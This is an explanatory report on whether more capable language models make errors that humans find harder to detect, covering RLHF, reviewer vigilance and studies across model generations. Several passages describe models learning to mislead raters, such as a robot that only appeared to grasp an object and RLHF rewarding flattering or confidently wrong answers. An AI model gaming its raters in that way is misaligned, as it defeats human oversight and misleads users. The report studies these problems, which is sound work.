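# Whether the errors of more capable language models become harder for humans to detect

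## What it means for an error to be harder to detect

OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (June 2024) that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, "its mistakes become more subtle". It said that the people who check ChatGPT's answers can find inaccuracies hard to spot, and called this "a fundamental limitation" of the way it trains its models. The article announced CriticGPT, a tool that helps these people by writing criticisms of ChatGPT's answers.

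Many researchers believe that errors become harder to find as large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, become more capable, but they often state this as a premise for another argument. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, write that as capabilities increase "it becomes harder to find their mistakes", then turn to whether models that check other models share their blind spots. OpenAI gave no figures for the trend either. Its experiments tested whether CriticGPT helps reviewers, not whether reviewers had become worse at checking newer versions of ChatGPT. The claim therefore needs evidence, and "harder to detect" can mean several things, which call for different evidence.

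### How human ratings train a model

The limitation OpenAI had in mind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. RLHF is part of post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines as everything after a model's first long training run, which uses mostly text from the web.

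*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT, an earlier relative of ChatGPT, was trained. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked outputs that the model had produced for the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. The language model then answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored these answers without any contractor rating them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

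In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write that last step as finding the version of the model that maximises the average of r(x) + λ(x). Here x is an output, r(x) is the reward model's score for it, and λ(x) is typically a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Neither term directly measures whether x is correct, so correctness affects training only through the raters, and only as far as they can recognise it.

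Training reinforces errors that human raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score it gets from the reward model that stands in for that person. Training pushes up the reward model's score. A higher score usually means a better answer, which is why RLHF works. But when the rater can't see an error, the wrong output earns the same score as a right one, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar outputs. A wrong answer can even outscore an honest one, because people tend to approve of assertive, long or flattering answers, according to earlier studies the paper cites.

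OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described an example of this effect that predates chatbots. A robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its behaviour from video clips. The robot ended up placing its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The two behaviours looked alike from that camera angle, and the robot was rewarded for how its behaviour looked, so it need not have intended anything. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which made the error visible. *Optimisation against the rater* is training that rewards whatever raters approve, including errors they cannot see.

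Newer methods use human judgements differently. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), so a rater's mistakes affect the model directly. With AI feedback, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a model judges outputs against a set of rules that people wrote, and its judgements replace or supplement human ones. Human raters then matter less for training, but someone still has to decide whether the resulting model is good.

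### Raters, detection rates and gold labels

A *rater* is a person who judges model outputs, for training or for evaluation. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a rater recognises as wrong. The *wrong-approval rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as right, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate. A *false alarm* is a correct output that a rater rejects. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, raises the possibility that raters might mark down correct answers from very capable models because they cannot fully follow them. A rater who rejects everything unfamiliar will have a high detection rate but will also reject correct outputs, so a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms.

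Measuring how hard errors are to detect requires knowing which outputs are wrong. The verdict that researchers treat as true is called the *gold label*, and it may come from tests, an answer key or experts without a time limit. For questions about long passages, Wen and colleagues used the answer that three to five untimed readers had settled on. For programs, they ran unit tests, with an average of 34 per problem.

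Ordinary records of checking are a poor measure of how often people miss errors, because they leave out the errors nobody noticed. Researchers therefore sometimes use *planted errors*, mistakes put into an output on purpose, so that they can count the misses. The OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used both planted bugs and bugs that an earlier rater had reported. The reported bugs were more natural but typically easier to spot, as one would expect, since a person had already caught each of them once.

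A rater may also recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to say what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) tested language models on solutions with known flaws and concluded that these are separate abilities and that explaining the error is harder. The detection rate defined above measures the easier ability, so a rater who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason still gets credit. McAleese and colleagues used a stricter measure, whether a reviewer's critique included a particular known bug, and this will usually give a lower figure.

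A detection rate also depends on the reviewers' time and skill. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ten minutes for a program. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of fifty minutes per item. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and could run the code and look things up, but they still sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular code library. The *detection burden* is the time and expertise needed to reach a given detection rate. Errors can become harder to detect in this sense while the detection rate stays the same, if reviewers spend more time or more skilled reviewers are hired.

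### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the errors of better models are harder to detect may mean any of the following:

1. The detection rate falls on the same tasks. Give an older and a newer model the same questions, and raters catch a smaller share of the newer model's errors.
2. The detection rate falls on the tasks that models are now given, which are harder than the old ones.
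3. More wrong answers get through in total.

OpenAI's announcement uses two meanings of "harder to detect" without separating them. Its mention of subtler mistakes suggests a comparison on similar tasks. Two sentences later, the concern is models that are "more knowledgeable than any person that could provide feedback", which mostly involves questions raters could not have judged in the first place.

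Errors can become harder to detect because stronger models move to harder tasks, whose answers are harder to check whoever wrote them. This is *task shift*. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) drew a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises with AI progress, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise. He expected RLHF to start failing at around the point where the models' tasks become too hard for raters to evaluate reliably. His example was a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code that other people wrote, so reviewers would struggle even if the model's bugs were no subtler than a human programmer's. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines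 as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

Researchers disagree on whether models have already reached that point. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. Two months later, the computer scientist Boaz Barak judged in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, on Windows on Theory, that models had arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could make them safe, and that alignment (getting models to do what people intend) was improving anyway. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since a person can understand an answer and still miss the mistake in it. Neither essay gives a rate at which people detect errors.

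This mixture also appears in research papers. Wen and colleagues open with task shift, saying that people use models for more complex tasks as the models become more capable. But they measure the detection rate on the same tasks, comparing a model before and after RLHF. They compute the wrong-approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both times. This restriction matters because a model that improves will stop making some errors, and those are unlikely to be a random sample of its errors.

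### A worked example with two models

Two hypothetical models, one older and one newer, each answer 100 questions. The older model gets 40 wrong, and raters catch 80% of those errors. The newer one gets 10 wrong, and raters catch only half. Raters also reject 10% of each model's correct answers.

| Out of 100 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers caught | 32 | 5 |
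| Wrong answers approved (missed errors) | 8 | 5 |
| Correct answers approved | 54 | 81 |
| All approved answers | 62 | 86 |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 12.9% | 5.8% |

The wrong-approval rate has gone from 20% to 50%, so any given error of the new model is much more likely to slip past. Yet fewer errors slip past, and an approved answer is less than half as likely to be wrong. In general, with an error rate e, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a, the wrong share of approved answers is

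e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

and a large enough fall in e can outweigh a good deal of damage to d. If the raters had caught none of the new model's errors, 10 would have got through, which is more than the old model's 8. The wrong share of approved answers would still have been only 11%.

The detection rate in the example can fall without any error becoming subtler. Suppose raters catch 90% of plain errors and 40% of subtle ones, whichever model made them. The old model makes 32 plain errors and 8 subtle ones, and raters catch on average 28.8 and 3.2 of these, or 80% of the total. The new model makes 2 plain errors and the same 8 subtle ones, and raters catch on average 1.8 and 3.2, or 50%. The rate drops thirty points because the new model makes thirty fewer plain errors. This is a *composition effect*, a fall in the average detection rate that occurs because there are fewer easily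 seen errors, not because any kind of error became subtler. The old model's higher detection rate is no reason to prefer it, since it comes from those thirty extra plain errors.

If people respond to the new model by giving it harder questions, a larger share of the answers they approve can be wrong. Suppose it gets 30 out of 100 wrong and raters still catch half of those errors. They then approve 15 wrong answers and 63 correct ones, so 19.2% of approved answers are wrong, a larger share than with the old model on the old questions. This can happen even if the new model is better than the old one on every question. The number of missed errors also depends on how many questions people ask. If raters miss 5 errors per hundred answers from the new model and 8 from the old, someone who asks the new model twice as many questions ends up with more missed errors than before (10 against 8).

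Unlike raters in an example, users do not check everything. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, May 2026) reported the worry that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI is accurate often enough. More wrong answers would then go unnoticed because people checked less, even if the errors were no subtler.

For a user, then, the share of accepted answers that are wrong matters most. The number of such errors also matters to someone who relies on thousands of answers. So does the harm each error does, which the table doesn't show, since five security holes can easily be worse than eight wrong dates.

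A trainer has more reason to care about the detection rate itself, on the model's current training tasks. Raters marked down four in five of the old model's errors but only half of the new one's. Training counts the errors they missed as good answers, so the new model gets fewer and less reliable corrections. Comparing the models on the same tasks also helps a trainer. If raters catch fewer errors on questions of the same difficulty, and the composition effect does not explain the drop, the training itself may be making wrong answers more convincing.

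## Theoretical reasons to expect harder or easier detection

The detection rate could fall as models improve for at least four reasons. Training could remove the errors that are easy to see, or it could reward errors that raters miss. People could give the models harder tasks. Reviewers could also become less alert once errors are rare. These can happen together, but they lead to different predictions, and a remedy for one may not fix another. There are also good arguments that better models should make errors easier to find.

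### Training removes the errors that raters catch

The composition effect needs the fewest assumptions. In the earlier example, the new model made fewer obvious errors, and training on human ratings can cause that change by itself. Suppose a model makes 40 errors on a set of questions, 30 obvious and 10 subtle, and raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. They catch 27 and 3, or 75% of the total. If training removes every error the raters caught and changes nothing else, the new model makes 10 errors on the same questions, 3 obvious and 7 subtle. At the same catch rates, raters catch an average of 2.7 and 2.1 of these, or 48% of the total.

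A second round of training would leave 0.3 obvious errors and 4.9 subtle ones, and raters would detect 33% of them. Further rounds would bring the detection rate closer to 30%, the rate for subtle errors, but never below it. The number of errors that raters miss would still fall, from 10 before training to 5.2 after one round and 3.5 after two.

There is an exact expression for the drop. If d is the chance that raters catch a given error, and d̄ is the average of d over all the model's errors, one round of training lowers the detection rate by

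Var(d) / (1 − d̄)

where Var(d) is the variance of d across errors. In the example this is 0.0675 / 0.25 = 0.27, the 27 points by which the rate fell. If all errors were equally easy to see, the variance would be zero and the rate would not move. The size of the composition effect therefore depends on how unequal errors are.

People do find some errors much harder to detect than others. In an experiment with language models' hallucinations (claims that the model made up), *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) found that people who had received no warning recognised 25% of the minor ones and 48% of the major ones. With these figures in place of 30% and 90%, a round of training would lower the detection rate only from 43% to 41%. It would also remove just 17 of the 40 errors, because the raters would detect so few. The large drop in the example therefore comes from the wide gap between the detection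 rates for its two kinds of error, and a gap that wide can't be assumed in general.

Real training is also less selective than the example. A model that learns from one corrected mistake may stop making similar mistakes that raters missed. More data or automatic tests can remove errors whether or not a person could have noticed them. If an improvement removed 30 of the 40 errors at random, the detection rate would stay at 75% on average.

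### Training rewards the errors that raters miss

The composition effect leaves existing subtle errors in place, but optimisation against the rater can add new ones, because it rewards wrong answers that raters approve. This should do little harm on questions the model can answer, because a right answer usually earns approval reliably. The harm should appear mostly where the model cannot find the right answer, or where an answer that only looks right is easier to produce.

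Suppose instead that training turns only 20 of the 30 errors raters caught into correct answers and the other 10 into subtle errors. The new model makes 3 obvious errors and 17 subtle ones. Total errors have halved and the detection rate has fallen to 39%, but raters now miss 12.2 errors, up from 10 before training. The composition effect alone cannot increase the number of missed errors on the same questions, so a rise is good evidence that something else is contributing.

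Training on answer keys or unit tests should not teach a model to make the kinds of errors people tend to miss, though it may teach it to make errors the tests don't catch. Wen and colleagues tested whether this mechanism occurs in practice, as a later section describes.

### Models move to harder tasks

Task shift requires only that the questions get harder, not that a model errs differently on any given question. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives examples of work that is hard to check, such as code with hidden security holes and engineering calculations whose errors go unnoticed until the building collapses in its first storm. The column also describes a working paper by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who sort economic activity by whether it is easy to automate and whether it is easy to verify. Work that is easy to automate but hard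 to verify falls into what they call the "runaway risk zone".

According to the same column, the history of image recognition shows that if you can measure something, you can automate it. If so, models should improve fastest on tasks with a clear measure of success, and their remaining errors should be concentrated in tasks without one. This composition effect across tasks would lower the detection rate even if nobody asked harder questions.

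There is some evidence that people have difficulty checking the work of software agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation, and a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks and did not gather evidence that would have exposed the particular problem. The study can't show that checking has become harder, since it did not compare the agent with a weaker one or with a human programmer.

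Comparing reviews of model and human work can test whether task shift alone makes errors harder to detect. If it does, reviewers should miss about as many errors in a person's work on the new tasks as in the model's, and they should catch errors on the old tasks as well as before.

### Reviewers become less alert when errors are rare

Someone who reviews a very good model's answers mostly sees correct ones. Psychologists have studied a similar situation in visual search, where people look for a particular object in a cluttered picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

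Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancer was present in only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

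The radiologists knew during the later session that they were in a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, and suggested that the task may have been too easy.

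People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because they become more reluctant to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "no target" but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets.

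A reviewer who behaves in this way may be perfectly sensible. Suppose each output gives a rater some impression of how suspicious it is. For correct outputs this impression follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for wrong outputs the mean is 2. A rater who wants to give as few mistaken verdicts as possible should reject an output when the impression exceeds

1 + ½ ln((1 − e) / e)

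where e is the share of outputs that are wrong. When e is 40%, the threshold is 1.2, and the rater catches 79% of errors and rejects 11% of correct outputs. When e is 10%, the threshold is 2.1, and the rater catches 46% of errors and rejects only 2% of correct outputs. A rater who minds misses more than false alarms would start from a lower threshold, but it would rise by the same amount.

So rarity alone can lower the detection rate much as in the composition example, even when all errors are equally subtle. But rarity also lowers the false alarm rate, while the composition effect gives no reason to expect raters to reject fewer correct answers.

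Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% and 50% of trials had a target, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention rather than a shift in threshold. Telling raters that misses are serious might help those with a high threshold, but bored raters need shorter sessions.

Laboratory figures may not carry over to people reading AI output. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but people who check AI answers seldom get feedback that quickly. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks have shifted the other way and started to count milder cases as targets. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies showing more extreme effects. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible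 comparisons had enough data to include.

Labelling work often comes with feedback, because platforms mix in items with known answers to monitor quality. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. A majority vote helps only if the typical voter is usually right. If three voters are each independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p when p is below one half.

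Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images but varied their share of the images that came with feedback. People who saw 50% cancerous cells in the feedback images missed fewer than those who saw 20%, though they also raised more false alarms. Image classifiers trained on the labels mostly inherited the misses. When people gave yes-or-no labels and 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, the labels missed 28% of cancerous cells and the classifiers missed 24%.

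### Vigilance in people who use AI

None of these experiments involved reviewing text from a language model. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the visual-search result to AI and concludes that highly accurate output can take more effort to verify as its accuracy improves, but this is an argument from analogy.

In the field experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations, whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker AI, even though they started from better recommendations. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. But this result is about the accuracy of the recruiters' final judgements rather than the share of the AI's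 errors they caught, and a recommendation about a job candidate is unlike a long written answer.

Some users describe the same change in themselves. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviews also suggest that many people deliberately check less after weighing the stakes and the time available.

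Checking less can indeed be the right choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled a worker whose AI drafts each contain an error with probability q. Finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and letting it through costs c minutes later on. A worker who wants to minimise total time should check for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where

q† = κ / (c − R)

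and should not check at all if q is below q†. The surprising consequence is that as long as checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts that go out with an error is always q†, however good the AI is. Better AI makes the work faster, and no cleaner.

In Lijo's example κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, which puts q† at about 0.85%. The detection rate is 1 − q†/q, so the worker catches 98% of errors if the AI errs in 40% of drafts, 92% if it errs in 10%, and 58% if it errs in 2%. This fall in detection leaves nobody worse off unless people misjudge the AI's error rate. A worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value will let through up to ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this prediction only on AI reviewers. When he understated the error rate tenfold, a wrong figure got past them in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he stated it correctly.

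The model assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters and that workers bear the later consequences of the errors they miss, which paid reviewers usually don't. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) writes the accuracy of the final work as 1 − p(1 − d), where p is the AI's error rate and d is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, which rises with effort. Raising d by ten points improves accuracy by four points if p is 40%, but by only a tenth of a point if p is 1%. When p is that low, an employer who pays by accuracy alone can barely distinguish a diligent reviewer from an idle one, and the paper proves that the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes similar work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on firms that must motivate staff to oversee reliable AI.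 An employer could get around the problem by planting errors and paying reviewers for those they find.

### Reasons to expect easier detection

The most important argument for optimism is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. The gap widens as such problems get harder. A computer can quickly multiply two numbers of several hundred digits, but recovering them from their product may be beyond any computer. A reviewer of such work can therefore be less capable than the model, as long as they can check its answers. If most useful work were like this, task shift would be much less of a worry.

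A lot of useful work has no clear test of correctness. A business plan, for example, can't be checked the way a product of two numbers can. Some claims are also far easier to refute than to confirm. One exploit proves that a program has a security hole, but confirming that it has none means ruling out every possible exploit. Omissions are hard to detect too. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes two errors in legal drafting: fabricated citations, which a lawyer can look up in a database, and missing controlling precedents, which nothing in the document points to. Finding a missing precedent means redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do.

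The evidence on omissions is less clear than that argument suggests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, perhaps because they knew what such a message should contain. But they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

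A more capable model may also make its work easier to check. It can cite sources, show its steps, write tests for its code or give a proof that a small, trusted program can verify line by line. In Lijo's model, these aids reduce κ, the time it takes to find an error. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts that go out with an error also halves. Greater accuracy alone would not achieve this until the model was good enough to use unchecked. On this view, whether detection gets easier depends on how developers use the extra capability.

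Each of these aids can fail. A machine-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, so a person still has to check that it matches what they wanted to prove. Written-out steps make errors easier to locate, but a plausible derivation can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing, especially if raters have rewarded derivations that look plausible.

Flagged doubt can help reviewers a great deal if the model tends to flag its wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers and flags 20 answers as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, which gives reviewers good reason to stay alert. Only 2.5% of the unflagged answers are wrong, but reviewers may hardly look at them and so miss the other two errors. The amount of review needed can also vary between models of almost equal accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites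 two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but which needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same level of reliability.

Finally, a capable model's remaining errors may be incoherent, varying randomly between attempts rather than being systematic. People could then detect them without knowing the subject, by asking the question again and checking whether the answers agree. Some machine errors are also easy to spot because they are so unlike human ones. In an example from the Straits Times column, an image classifier labelled pure static as a robin with more than 99.5% certainty.

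But asking the model again won't reveal an error it makes every time. It also doesn't help much with long outputs, because two good answers can differ in many harmless ways. A random slip deep in a long program is still hard to find. Bizarre errors should be among the first that training on human ratings removes.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A falling average detection rate fits all four mechanisms, so studies need to compare something more specific.

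| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Composition effect | Raters catch each kind of error as often as before, but the model makes fewer of the easily seen kinds |
| Optimisation against the rater | After training on human ratings, the model makes more errors that raters miss on the same questions; training on answer keys does not have this effect |
| Task shift | Raters do as well as ever on the old tasks, and on the new tasks they miss as many errors in human work |
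| Reduced vigilance | Raters catch the same errors less often when more correct outputs surround them, and they also reject fewer correct outputs; planting extra errors reverses both changes |
| Easier checking | Raters reach the same detection rate in less time, or with less expertise, on errors of the same kind |

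## Comparisons of human judgement across model generations

The most direct test of whether errors have become harder to detect is to show people answers from weaker and stronger models and count the errors they miss. Several studies do part of this. Some track how models' errors change without asking people to find them, and others ask people to judge answers from many models but report only one combined result.

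### How errors changed across 32 models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration. The newest, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, came out in 2023, so the results may not hold for current models. Seventeen of the models were "raw", meaning trained only to continue text. The other 15, which the researchers call "shaped-up", had been trained further to follow instructions, nine of them with human feedback.

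The models answered thousands of questions of five kinds. They added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions from basic to graduate level, and transformed information, for example by rescheduling an agenda. The researchers worded every question in 15 different ways, collected about 4.2 million answers and scored them automatically. They also gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, an estimate of how often the average person would expect people to fail. The difficulty is 18 for unscrambling "efe" and 50 for unscrambling "ngiotuq".

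Zhou and colleagues use *difficulty concordance* to mean the degree to which a model's errors begin where people would expect them to. Concordance is perfect if a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. If accuracy instead falls evenly from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, difficulty and failure are very strongly correlated, but no question is easy enough to leave unchecked. The measure is therefore higher when accuracy drops more sharply. When accuracy falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, the measure depends on the slope at the steepest point.

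When concordance is high, people checking answers can skip the easy questions and spend their time on the hard ones. The shaped-up models answered more questions correctly than the raw models but had lower concordance. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. The one exception the researchers report is GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

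They also sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, a hedge or a reply that does not answer the question. Avoidance fell steadily from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, a 2022 model trained with RLHF, and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced much of it. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly rather than avoided rose with the computing power used in training.

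The fall in avoidance is less bad than it looks in one respect, because raw models mostly avoided questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, not out of caution. Shaped-up models more often gave a reason for not answering, such as not knowing. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, though too little to make up for the overall fall.

For detection, however, gibberish is equivalent to an honest refusal, because nobody will mistake either for a correct answer. Suppose an older model fails on 60 questions out of 100, with 40 avoidant answers and 20 wrong ones, while a newer model fails on 40, with 2 avoidant answers and 38 wrong ones. If people accept 30% of the wrong answers from either model, they accept 6 from the older model and 11.4 from the newer one. People therefore accept nearly twice as many wrong answers from the newer model, although it is more accurate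 and its wrong answers are no subtler. If they also accept all the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 13% to 16%. This goes beyond the composition effect, which only removes visible failures, because the newer model has replaced many of them with wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused some of this, since training has usually penalised answers that sound uncertain. Users then lose a useful cue to an answer's reliability. *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability* (Ashbach, 2025) describes research in which people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

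### How well people judged the answers

Zhou and colleagues also ran a survey to see whether people could make up for the models' unreliability. The participants, mostly non-experts recruited online for £9 an hour, judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or avoidant, and could also say they were unsure. The article's main text plots the results against difficulty but doesn't give the number of participants or an overall error rate.

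Press reports give figures but interpret them differently. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, participants typically mistook 10% to 40% of wrong answers for right ones. SiliconANGLE's *Even as larger AI models improve, answering more questions leads to more* (2024) gives 10% for easy questions and 40% for difficult ones. Engadget's version fits the article better, because Zhou and colleagues found low rates of this mistake only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, so people often accepted wrong answers to other kinds of easy questions too.

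It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of all outputs or only of wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as how often people believe that an output is correct when it is not. They expected it to be low for easy questions partly because models should make fewer errors there, which suggests that they counted accepted errors as a share of all outputs. Engadget treats the figure as a share of wrong outputs, which would make it the wrong-approval rate. If people wrongly accept 20% of all outputs, they could be accepting 40% of the errors of models that are wrong half the time, or 80% of the errors of models that are wrong a quarter of the time.

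The differences between tasks are easier to interpret. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, even if they couldn't have solved it. To check which city within 98 km of Altea in Spain has the most inhabitants, a person has to know the region or look it up. This supports the argument that people can supervise a model that is better than they are if its answers are easy to check. But answers can quickly become harder to check, even within one task. People could reliably supervise additions only when the sums were easy, although the method for checking a long sum is the same as for a short one. Presumably most people paid £9 an hour will not add two 60-digit numbers by hand.

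The models made more errors on harder questions, and participants could tell which questions were hard, but participants did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the research, people often accepted wrong answers to hard questions even though they had the option to say they weren't sure. But many of these questions were beyond most participants, and people who know the subject might do much better.

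The survey cannot show whether people are worse at detecting newer models' errors, because the main text breaks the results down by task and difficulty but not by model. If half of the wrong answers came from old models and half from new ones, and people accepted 30% overall, they might have accepted 10% of the old models' errors and 50% of the new models', or 30% of each, or 50% and 10%. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, says in the press release that models are "becoming increasingly unreliable from a human point of view". The evidence for "increasingly" comes from the models' answers, in which wrong answers replaced avoidant ones. The survey shows that people miss many errors, which would be a problem even if they had always missed this many.

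In an online document accompanying their article, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from four models of 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview turned "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it unscrambled "myyum" as "mummy" instead of "yummy". On questions from the hardest 1%, the o1 models sometimes worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. These examples are anecdotal, and no participants judged them. The "mummy" example also shows that an unexpected error need not be subtle, since the answer has three m's and the puzzle has two. However, people may not bother to check the answer to such an easy question.

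### Which kinds of error disappear

Knowing which kinds of error become rarer as models improve is useful even without a detection rate for each model. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that errors are becoming "ever subtler and harder to spot". They developed Scarecrow, a method for crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to mark errors in text. After training and a test, the workers read paragraphs that continued the first sentence of a news article, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They highlighted each problem, chose one of ten error types and explained what was wrong.

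The workers marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. The researchers included paragraphs from real news articles for comparison and measured the share of text that workers had marked with each type of problem.

| Type of problem | Trend |
|---|---|
| Facts the worker knew to be wrong, violations of common sense, incoherence | Fell as models got larger |
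| Straying from the prompt, bad arithmetic, grammar | Did not improve further with GPT-3 |
| Self-contradiction, repetition | Rose in medium or large models, but were rarer in human text |
| Claims the worker would have to look up, technical jargon | Most common in human text |

These results partly support the composition effect. Incoherence, one of the most visible kinds of error, declined, but arithmetic mistakes, which readers can often check, and grammar mistakes, which are easy to see, did not keep declining. Self-contradictions became more common because GPT-2 Small was so often incoherent that it made few claims definite enough to conflict. A more capable model can therefore make errors that a weaker one had little opportunity to make.

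Claims that readers would have to look up add to the work of detecting errors, even when the claims are true. Human journalists include many of them, because good reporting is full of names, dates and figures. If models come to write more like journalists, their text will take longer to check.

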